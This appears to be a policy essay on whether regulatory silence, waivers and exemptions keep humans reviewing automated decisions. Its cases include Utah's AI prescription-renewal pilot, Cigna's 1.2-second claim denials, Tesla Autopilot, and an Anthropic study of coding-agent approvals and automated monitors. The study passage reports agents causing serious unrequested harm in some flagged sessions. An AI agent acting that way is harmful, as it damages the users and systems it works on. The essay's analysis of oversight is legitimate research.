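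The RISE Act comes closer to making immunity depend on what the reviewer does. It defines a learned professional partly as someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools. A court might conclude that a doctor who approved everything did not fit the definition, which would leave the developer without immunity. Developers would then have a reason to discourage careless approval. But a court could also read those words as a general description of licensed professions, which would give developers little reason to do so.

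Under the SCHUFA ruling, it matters how closely outcomes follow the software, so a token reviewer is less useful. But agreement with the software is an imperfect measure of a reviewer's care. If the software is right 99% of the time, a diligent reviewer will agree with it about 99% of the time. A regulator that relied on agreement rates alone could penalize the use of good software, or encourage staff to overturn a few sound decisions for show. It would learn more by slipping known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they caught.

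Better AI makes the problem harder. The FDA's 2017 test would have excluded from the safe harbor any software that found something a doctor couldn't. *Genetic database software as medical devices* reports a concern that complex algorithms are "eroding" the value of human review, because reviewers can't meaningfully second-guess the results. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA asks for a plain-language summary of the software's general approach. A doctor could understand that summary without being able to verify a particular answer. This condition could keep doctors reviewing results long after their reviews had stopped catching many errors.

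### Did developers keep a human because of these rules?

The most direct evidence comes from voluntary guidelines for designing medium-risk software, published in 2017 by an industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition. According to the news site Healthcare Dive, the guidelines test whether the software shows its clinical reasoning, whether the user could decide without the software, and whether the user has enough time to reflect. The aim was to leave the user "firmly in control", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health IT coalition drafts clinical decision support guidelines*.

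Thompson (2017), a lawyer who has represented the coalition, wrote in *Why New Guidelines Are the Best Way to Address Medium-Risk CDS Software* that Congress had "created an incentive" to follow the guidelines because doing so would help show that a product fell outside FDA regulation. That supports the idea that an exemption can encourage companies to design products that keep a human in place. But the coalition was also considering liability and good practice, and Thompson did not name any product that would otherwise have been autonomous.

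The dispute over the 2022 guidance suggests that developers design their products to fit the exemption's terms. Critics complained that the FDA was making them build artificial choices into their tools, according to Frier Levitt. But Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, was among those that found the new clarity helpful, MedTech Dive reported. In 2023 the coalition petitioned the agency to let exempt software recommend a single diagnosis or treatment. The petition is weak evidence that the coalition's members would have built autonomous products, because it sought fewer restrictions on what their software could show a doctor, not permission to remove the doctor.

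A more recent example is also ambiguous. *From Days to Minutes* describes the human oversight of its triage agent as consistent with the FDA's updated guidance. It doesn't say that the guidance was the reason for the oversight, which may not exempt the agent from regulation as a device anyway. The FDA treats software as a device if it predicts heart-failure hospitalizations from daily readings, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, even when it advises a professional.

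Researchers could test the effect by recording what dosing tools showed doctors before September 2022, between then and January 2026, and afterwards. If companies were adding options only to stay exempt, many tools should have switched to a single answer once the FDA relaxed its policy. Such a switch would show that the exemption affects design, but not that it keeps a human involved.

Europe offers a better comparison for that purpose. Under EU device rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into a regulated class by default, so a company can't usually avoid regulation by adding a clinician. If the American exemption keeps humans in place, companies that sell similar software in both markets should be more willing to offer an autonomous version in Europe, where they already have to pay for device approval. Researchers would have to allow for differences in how doctors are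 paid and sued, and for the extra evidence European regulators may require for software that acts alone.

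## What happened when Utah waived the rule that a clinician must renew prescriptions?

Utah's waiver set a schedule for taking doctors out of prescription renewals, but the latest public evidence doesn't show that this has happened. Doctronic's software has handled renewal requests since December 2025, and the plan is for most renewals to go out before a doctor sees them. In the summer of 2026, a doctor was still approving every renewal first. Even so, the pilot is the most direct test of the claim about permission, because Utah waived the rule that kept a human in the process.

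### What the state set aside

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, within the Department of Commerce. The office can adjust how a rule applies to one company, but only the legislature or the responsible agency can change the rule for everyone. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* lists the forms of relief a company can negotiate, including exemptions, safe harbors, capped penalties and time to fix a violation, such as 30 days.

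Zach Boyd, who directs the office, said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that some applicants face an ambiguous law, while others face a law that forbids their product. Doctronic mainly faced a prohibition. Earlier agreements covered ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

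The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that Doctronic's contract began in October 2025 and its first renewals followed in December. The state announced the pilot on January 6. The software can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs that treat conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot excludes painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs. The software can't start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

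Utah's pilot began with doctors' oversight and was meant to drop it later, but some early coverage suggested that the oversight had already ended. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) called it the first US pilot to let AI prescribe without a doctor's oversight.

### When a doctor can stop checking first

Under the original agreement, doctors could stop reviewing renewals in advance after the first 250 in total. The list had about 190 drugs, so that averaged little more than one renewal per drug. The software could therefore have begun renewing some drugs on its own before a doctor had checked any of its renewals for them.

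The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed this so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 renewals in that group and only with the office's approval. After-the-fact review and sampling still follow. The office also took two drugs off the list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

In April, the state told its medical board that every group was still in the first phase. They were still in that phase in July, when the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to Perrone. Fierce Healthcare also found the pilot still in its first phase seven months after it began.

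The evidence for the autumn is thinner. The office's FAQ, which covers pilots announced in October, explains how a group of medicines can advance but doesn't name any group that has. The office expects companies to publish their current phase and the date of each move, so any change should be public. Doctronic's first 12-month term was due to end in October, and the office said it would have to decide whether to continue it. In November, Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the service as still open to patients.

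### What the early data show

The finding that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases comes from results that the office published in May, covering the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's account of what the doctors then decided works out as follows for every 1,000 cases:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Software recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
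| Software recommended renewal, and neither doctor found it appropriate | 22 |
| Software passed the case on, and the doctor agreed with that | 193 |
| Software passed the case on, and the doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Doctronic prefers the figure of 97%, which also counts cases where only the second doctor agreed. But the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so this review could only raise the agreement rate. A more balanced test would also send a second doctor some of the 655 renewals that the first had approved.

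Doctors don't always agree with one another, so their rate of agreement is a better benchmark for the software than 100%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides that the office prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, but it gives no numbers.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone can't show that the software is safe to use independently. It opposed autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence, including evidence on whether the software misses clinically significant problems, and warned of automation bias. The state later began its own review of the company's figures with ten volunteer clinicians.

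Doctronic has reported no adverse events. This is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone, because a doctor could stop each bad renewal before the patient took the drug.

The system was overcautious in 87 cases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it approved all 87, the share of cases it handled would rise from 72% to about 81%. But TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quoted the state office as welcoming overcaution in a new system and saying "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

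### What does "completed by the AI" mean?

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained quite different figures, which Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600.

Nonalgorithmic doesn't define "completed". Most likely it means that the software recommended a renewal, which a doctor then checked. It can't have meant that renewals went out unchecked while doctors had to review them first.

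Even so, the two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. If the software had recommended renewal for 72% of 2,317 requests, it would have made about 1,670 recommendations. The 72% may leave out requests that ended early, for example because the patient gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a drug that wasn't on the list. In that case, 600 recommendations would imply about 830 assessed cases, and roughly 1,500 requests would have ended before the software reached a decision. Or "completed" may have a narrower meaning.

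Even if doctors stopped reviewing cases first, the pilot would automate less than 26% of all requests, or 72% of assessed cases.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the software and flagged a safety concern. If the reviewed renewals were the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, that is at least 2.2%, more than ten times the 0.2% used in the cost model. A disagreement doesn't mean a patient was injured, and after about three months the state said the disagreements reported so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But in the final phase, doctors check only 5 to 10% of renewals, after they have gone out, so they would expect to see only about one of those 13.

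### The medical board's call for suspension

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot from the news. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

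The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They added that the board's role was advisory and that its members should have acted in a public meeting. Their main reason for refusing was that a doctor was reviewing every refill, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

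The state's point that prior review was still in place answered the board's immediate worry, but not its objection to the pilot's plan to remove that review. That point will stop being true for each group of medicines when the group reaches the second phase.

The board has gained some influence through a working group on AI, which meets with the office regularly and comments on proposals before the state approves them. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, criticized an emerging approach in which companies define their own benchmarks and persuade regulators to accept them. The office replies that companies can only propose benchmarks, which the office and the licensing agency must approve.

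### What the software can't see

Doctronic checks a patient's prescriptions through Surescripts, a national network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. That record lacks most of what the patient's own doctor would have on file, such as blood tests, blood pressure readings and notes from recent visits. Nonalgorithmic reports that Jaiswal and colleagues made this point in JAMA Internal Medicine in August, writing that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The software therefore relies on patients to supply the missing information when it decides whether to pass a difficult case to a doctor, and patients may not know about a problem such as failing kidneys.

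In a May 6 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) had accepted that a full medical history is most useful for long-term conditions, which are the ones the pilot covers. But it argued that ordinary renewals often fall short of a full-history review too. Busy clinics approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber.

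The memo compared three options. Utah could require Doctronic to either obtain the patient's records or arrange a free video appointment, it could encourage patients to accept one of these, or it could leave the pilot unchanged. The office recommended encouraging patients. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and a requirement might exclude people the pilot could help most.

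One reason it gave for the lighter option was that doctors already reviewed every renewal. Another, which is open to question, was that the drug list left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes the thyroid hormone levothyroxine and a heart failure drug, both of which need blood tests for safe use. The memo itself proposed that patients on certain blood thinners have current test results on file before a refill.

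For those blood thinners, the office also proposed a doctor's visit at about 90 days and then twice a year. It suggested similar visits for long-term steroids and one diuretic. Patients would then see a doctor at fixed intervals, even if the software renewed their prescriptions by itself in between.

### Who would pay for a mistake?

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, argued in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear, TechTarget reported. Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system after it has been accepted, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original did. Utah lists Mello as one of its advisers on healthcare AI.

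Doctronic's terms of service gave critics good reason to worry. According to the office's May memo, they included a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms in August that capped damages, denied any doctor–patient relationship and required individual arbitration. The office now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

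Such terms affect oversight as well as compensation. If a cap cut L in the cost model from $1,000 to $200, extra errors would cost the firm 40 cents per decision instead of $2, and it would have less reason to keep a doctor. The waiver is therefore a fair test of autonomy only if patients can still recover their losses.

Every refill will carry a physician's name in all three phases. The office says the physician approves each one "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the software. In the later phases, the named doctor would be accountable for a renewal they had not seen before it went out.

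### Why the FDA's silence mattered

Utah's waiver did not change federal law. In *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), Sara Gerke, who worked with Price on the liability of doctors who use AI, asked whether the software in a later Utah pilot was a medical device that needed FDA permission.

Bressman thinks Doctronic's software is a device under the FDA's own guidance, but Utah agrees with the company that state medical law governs it. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, and Bressman takes the bill as a sign that current law is unsettled. In April the bill was still in committee.

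The FDA could have intervened by saying that the software needed its authorization. By April, when Bressman wrote, it had not commented publicly on the pilot, and Doctronic said it had not been in touch with the agency. In July the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted Oskowitz as saying of the company's approach to regulation, "We try not to get too deep into the weeds."

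Regulatory silence didn't stop Doctronic from building a product designed to work without a doctor. If the FDA had insisted on its own review first, the product would probably have launched much later. In the cost model, the FDA's signal lowered q, the chance of a penalty, but Doctronic can't rely on that signal as it could on a no-action letter.

The pilot doesn't show whether federal silence alone would have led Doctronic to keep a doctor, because the agreement with Utah required one anyway. The second phase, in which renewals go out before a doctor reviews them, would be a better test. While a doctor approves every renewal, the company can at least argue that its software only supports a professional's decision, but it can't argue that once the review comes afterward. If Utah allowed a group of medicines to move to the second phase and Doctronic still reviewed those renewals in advance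 until the FDA stated its position, that would be good evidence that federal silence alone can lead a company to keep a doctor.

### The agreements that followed

Utah has used much the same sequence for other companies. Legion Health's software may renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Nolla Health's software may go further and issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels.

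| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software may do | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start and renew topical acne drugs |
| Prior review | First 250 renewals in each group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| After-the-fact review | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| Later checks | Monthly sample | Monthly sample | Weekly sample |

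Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors to leave prior review, and more than 99% to leave the second phase. Doctronic's 97% agreement rate, which counts a second doctor's opinion in its favor, would not have met the first threshold.

Nolla's path is shorter, although the office says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. For pilots of this kind, the office asks for 95% agreement and no missed conditions that should have stopped the software. By the rule of thumb used for automated financial advice, 100 error-free reviews rule out only error rates above about 3%. However, a wrong acne cream is less dangerous than a wrong heart drug, and the software can choose only from treatments approved in advance and can't treat severe acne. The office also says two doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage.

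The state approved two other companies at about the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans. Neither had begun by early October. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported that all three new pilots could eventually provide care without human review. The office's slides for the medical board mentioned about 40 more proposals. The waiver has plainly encouraged companies to plan for autonomy, whatever it has done to doctors' work so far. (Lawmakers in other states have shown interest in similar programs.)

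### How soon could doctors step back?

So far the pilot has used a lot of doctors' time. In the early data, Doctronic's physicians made about 1,065 checks for every 1,000 cases. A doctor checked every case, and a second doctor checked the 65 renewals that the first had questioned. The physicians' work may have saved the patients' own doctors some work.

Doctronic also may not have needed the waiver for much of this. Doctors at telehealth companies already renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and in the first phase Doctronic's software gathers the information while a licensed doctor makes the decision. The agreement does protect a doctor who has no direct contact with the patient, which may have made this phase easier to launch, but only the second phase clearly depends on the waiver.

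The company has a financial reason to reduce doctors' review of renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients pay $4 per renewal. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour (an illustrative figure), two minutes of review costs the whole fee.

The new trigger could make the wait long. Fewer than 600 requests were completed in nine months, or under 67 a month. Suppose the 190 drugs fall into ten groups and every completed request counts towards the 250 that each group needs. Doctors would then have to review 2,500 renewals in advance before all ten groups could move to the next stage. At that pace, this would take more than three years, longer than even a fully extended agreement.

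Demand won't be spread evenly, though. If half of the completed requests were for blood pressure drugs, that group would have had nearly 300 by the end of September, enough to qualify if its results were good and the office agreed. A group with 5% of requests would have had about 30. Doctors would therefore stop reviewing the most requested medicines first, and might keep reviewing rarely requested ones until the agreement ended, even if those were just as safe to renew.

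## When does silence remove humans?

Utah had to waive a rule before software could renew prescriptions without a doctor. But where anything not prohibited is allowed, a firm can automate without asking anyone. Many users of AI coding tools have stopped approving each action, though no regulator told them they could. Silence can also weaken oversight when the law requires a human but nobody has specified how much that person must do. At one American insurer, for example, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied.

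### Laboratory tests that the FDA left alone

A laboratory-developed test is a medical test that a single laboratory designs and runs, as many hospitals do with genetic tests. The FDA has had power over medical devices since 1976 and long held that these tests were devices, but it generally chose not to enforce the device rules on them. A laboratory could launch a test without showing the agency evidence that it worked. When the FDA tried to end this policy, it estimated that about 1,200 laboratories were offering some 80,000 such tests.

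The FDA's policy on these laboratory tests was enforcement discretion rather than silence, but in practice it gave laboratories a permissive default. On May 6, 2024, the FDA issued a rule to end the policy. According to the law firm McCarter & English, the rule would have phased out enforcement discretion in five stages, starting in May 2025. A federal judge in Texas struck it down on March 31, 2025, about five weeks before the first stage. Papagiannopoulos writes in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that the regulation of these tests had been among the most contested issues in food and drug law for decades.

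The judge found that the FDA had exceeded its authority. The agency did not appeal, and on September 19 it restored the old text, as AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports. AABB, a blood-banking association, had opposed the rule. Laboratories are now in a stronger position than before, because the FDA would probably need a new court ruling or an act of Congress to regulate these tests, although the trade magazine CLP described the change as a return to enforcement discretion.

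The tests spread without FDA review, but humans stayed involved because a separate federal law requires laboratories to have a qualified director and trained staff. One regulator's restraint removes humans only if no other law requires them.

### Steering software and steering wheels

A US carmaker doesn't need the government's approval to sell a new model. It certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand a recall if it later finds a defect. No federal standard covered software that steers, so Tesla could switch on its Autopilot steering feature in customers' cars in October 2015 without asking regulators first.

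By December 2023, about 2 million Teslas on US roads had Autopilot, an average increase of roughly 250,000 a year. Tesla then recalled nearly all of them because NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. When NHTSA did act, it asked for more human involvement, and the remedy was a software update that gave drivers more warnings.

Vehicles without manual controls have spread much more slowly. Several safety standards were written for human drivers, who need things like mirrors and a brake pedal, so a company that wanted to leave these out generally had to apply for an exemption. The main kind of exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, a hundredth of Autopilot's yearly average. Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles with no room for a driver, applied in October 2018 and waited about 15 months for a decision. General Motors applied in January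 2018 for a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and withdrew its application in 2020 before receiving a decision.

Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, tried to do without an exemption. In 2022 it declared that its vehicle met the standards despite having no steering wheel. NHTSA investigated, and in August 2025 it closed the case and granted Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles.

This comparison measures how fast two products spread, not how fast drivers disappeared. Autopilot requires a driver to supervise it. Waymo, the company that did most to remove drivers, kept the steering wheel. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, using ordinary minivans that met federal standards without an exemption. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. The restrictive default held back new vehicle designs, but federal law left it mostly to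 the states to decide who must drive, and Arizona allowed cars to operate with no one in the driver's seat.

### How often do people approve what coding agents do?

No regulator requires a programmer to approve each action that an AI agent takes, so whether they do depends on the agent's settings and the programmer's choice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. People who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

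Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that they had moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. But The Decoder reported that experienced users didn't intervene much more often. Experience may not explain all of the difference, because people who go on to use an agent 750 times were probably keener to delegate from the start.

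In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and small-team users for approval by default. An automated check now reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as reasons that users had been approving 97% of the requests they saw and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped approvals altogether. Large business customers had to opt in at first, and anyone can switch back to manual approval unless an administrator has locked the setting.

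Anthropic also tested how well people review the agent's approval requests. It paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a practice environment and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

| | Dangerous commands stopped, of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 143 | 13.6% |
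| Automated check | 937 | 89.0% |
| Both together | 943 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that humans stopped only six commands that the automated check allowed. A human reviewer would therefore have added 0.6 percentage points of protection. The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

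This is a company's study of its own product, and the testers weren't risking their own code. But the 97% approval rate comes from real use and fits the same pattern. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. That evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

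Coding is a favorable case for autonomy. Programmers can test software before releasing it, and in Anthropic's earlier study only 0.8% of agents' actions, across all kinds of work, appeared irreversible. Humans also often stay involved at a later stage. Adobe's engineers, for instance, let the agent build and check web pages by itself, then review the finished changes themselves. Adobe's automated share of decisions is high if each command counts as a decision, but it may be close to zero if only published changes count.

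### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 on how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled these reviews. Its system, PxDx, checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for denial. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

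Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, and one doctor denied 121,000 of them. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a fuller reply, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI or an algorithm, and that it covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna said that PxDx approved the vast majority of claims automatically and that its denials made up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. It also said that nobody went without care, because the review happened after treatment, and that most patients paid nothing extra.

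Those points suggest the harm was limited, but they don't answer the complaint that doctors weren't really reviewing claims. Some patients did get bills. One man owed $350 for a vitamin D test, which had confirmed that he was deficient. Cigna paid only after he lost one appeal and an outside doctor reviewed his file, seven months after the test.

Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims without any review because examining them cost more than paying, so the system didn't simply replace careful reviewers. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, while a conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so denying those claims made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on them.

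The law plainly required a doctor but was less clear about how much the doctor had to do. A former executive who helped conceive the system said colleagues thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone", and that Cigna's lawyers approved it. Cigna had used it for more than a decade when the story appeared. Maryland's insurance regulator told reporters that the system as described raised "some red flags". California's insurance department then began coordinating an investigation with other states, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

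Patients also sued. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) concerned insurance plans that promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna argued that its doctors' sign-off was enough, but the judge held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true. Some claims failed because three of the patients had never gone through PxDx. The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

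### The cheapest way to keep a human

The cost model compared a $4 reviewer with no reviewer, but a firm can also hire someone who only signs. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, as in the Utah example, 1.2 seconds of it costs 4 cents. Suppose the lender from the model faces silence under a restrictive default, signing catches no errors, and there is a 2% chance that a court later rules that signing wasn't enough.

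| Choice | Review | Extra errors | Legal risk | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | $4.00 | $0 | $0 | $4.00 |
| Signature only | $0.04 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.04 |
| No human | $0 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |

The signature is the cheapest option because it costs almost nothing and removes most of the legal risk. Careful review becomes cheaper once the chance of a court rejecting the signature rises above about 4%. A ruling like the one in the Cigna case could therefore do more for oversight than another rule requiring a human to decide.

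### Can reviewers catch the errors?

Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that such policies can make matters worse. In Green's view, people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the promise of a human reviewer reassures the public about flawed systems and lets agencies and software companies avoid responsibility for the harm those systems cause.

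Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the algorithm. Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are instead building rules for government AI that include human review, according to Tech Policy Press, which warned that systems meant to save time can make officials more likely to defer to them.

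Part of Green's argument is hard to test because it depends on whether agencies would have held back if they couldn't point to a reviewer. Researchers can much more easily study whether reviewers catch errors. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

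Training doesn't solve the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six fictional patients. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% with the unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

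In a third study, which is closer to everyday approval work, Biro and colleagues asked 20 American primary care doctors to check 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Doctors sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reported, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors. All but one doctor sent at least one reply that contained an error (Medical Economics).

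These experiments included planted errors in 22% to 50% of the cases where errors could occur. Good software makes far fewer errors, and a reviewer who rarely sees one probably becomes less watchful, as Anthropic's testers did. But no real patients were at risk in these studies, and a doctor might check more carefully when a patient could be harmed.

People can be good reviewers when they have their own knowledge to check against. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can check a note against what the patient said, but one approving a stranger's claim from two codes has nothing to compare them with.

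The choice of reviewer matters too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while collecting greenhouse gas data from company reports. Their attitudes to AI predicted their success better than their demographics did.

In the RISE Act example, a professional who caught two-thirds of the AI's errors prevented $2 of harm per case. One who caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would prevent only 41 cents, so a firm would have little reason other than the law to spend $4 on the review.

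### Is a weak reviewer better than none?

Even a reviewer who misses most errors may be worth keeping, because someone has to be able to stop the system when it goes badly wrong, and someone has to answer for what it does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two tests of real human control. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behavior must be traceable to a person who understood and could influence it.

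The Cigna case gives this reply some support. A requirement that a firm meets only on paper can still give a court something to enforce. The patients could challenge Cigna's method partly because their plans promised that a medical director would decide. If the plans had let software decide alone, patients could still have disputed each denial, but they would have had much less basis for challenging the system that produced them.

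But a doctor who signs 121,000 denials in two months can't have understood each one. Holding that doctor responsible could even shield the executives who chose the list and set the pace. A person can also have the power to stop a system without approving every decision. For example, an experienced programmer can watch an agent and interrupt it, and a bank manager can switch off a faulty fraud filter.

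Anthropic makes a similar argument against laws that would require approval of every action. It would instead judge oversight by whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if lawmakers agree. Its evidence also comes mostly from coding, where mistakes are unusually easy to see. In medicine or lending, a person monitoring an agent may not notice a wrong decision until a patient falls ill or a borrower complains. Reviewing decisions in advance is more useful there, if the reviewer has enough time and information to do it properly.

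### When silence protects oversight

Regulatory silence protects human oversight only if acting without a human is already legally risky. If it isn't, firms automate without asking, as robo-advisers did. Firms must also believe that somebody will enforce the law. Doctronic launched without waiting for the FDA to take a position, and Zoox built vehicles without steering wheels before NHTSA had agreed to them.

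Legal doubt gives a firm a reason to keep a human only if the human also reduces the risk that worries the firm. Doubt about fair-lending law, for instance, gave Upstart no reason to keep analysts who checked payslips, because their checks didn't reduce that risk. A doctor who can show that a prescription received proper attention does reduce the risk of a malpractice claim.

Finally, the firm has to be unsure whether a token reviewer would satisfy a court. If it is confident that a signature is enough, it will pay only for that, whereas doubt gives it a reason to allow reviewers more time, show them the evidence and record how often they change the result. Silence about whether a human is needed can therefore protect oversight, provided courts and regulators have made clear that a human who merely signs doesn't count.

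These conditions are most likely to hold in licensed professions, at established firms with a lot to lose, and least likely in work that no law ever reserved for people. Much of the early use of AI agents was in such unreserved work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's study.

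## Should governments use these levers to set the pace?

Regulatory silence and waivers are blunt tools for controlling how fast software replaces human reviewers. Silence doesn't protect reviewers in work that no law reserves for people, and the main waiver bill in the US Congress would leave in place many of the laws that do reserve work for people. Small supervised tests carry less risk, and regulators could learn more from them. But under most of the available designs, the public would not learn how often a person reviewed a decision.

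### What does delay buy?

The philosopher David Collingridge set out the usual case for delay in 1980. Society can easily change a new technology but doesn't yet know its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, people depend on it and change is hard. A hospital that keeps its reviewers for a few more years can still decide to keep them for good, while one that has dismissed them may struggle to find replacements. Regulatory silence is also politically easy, since no legislator has to vote for it.

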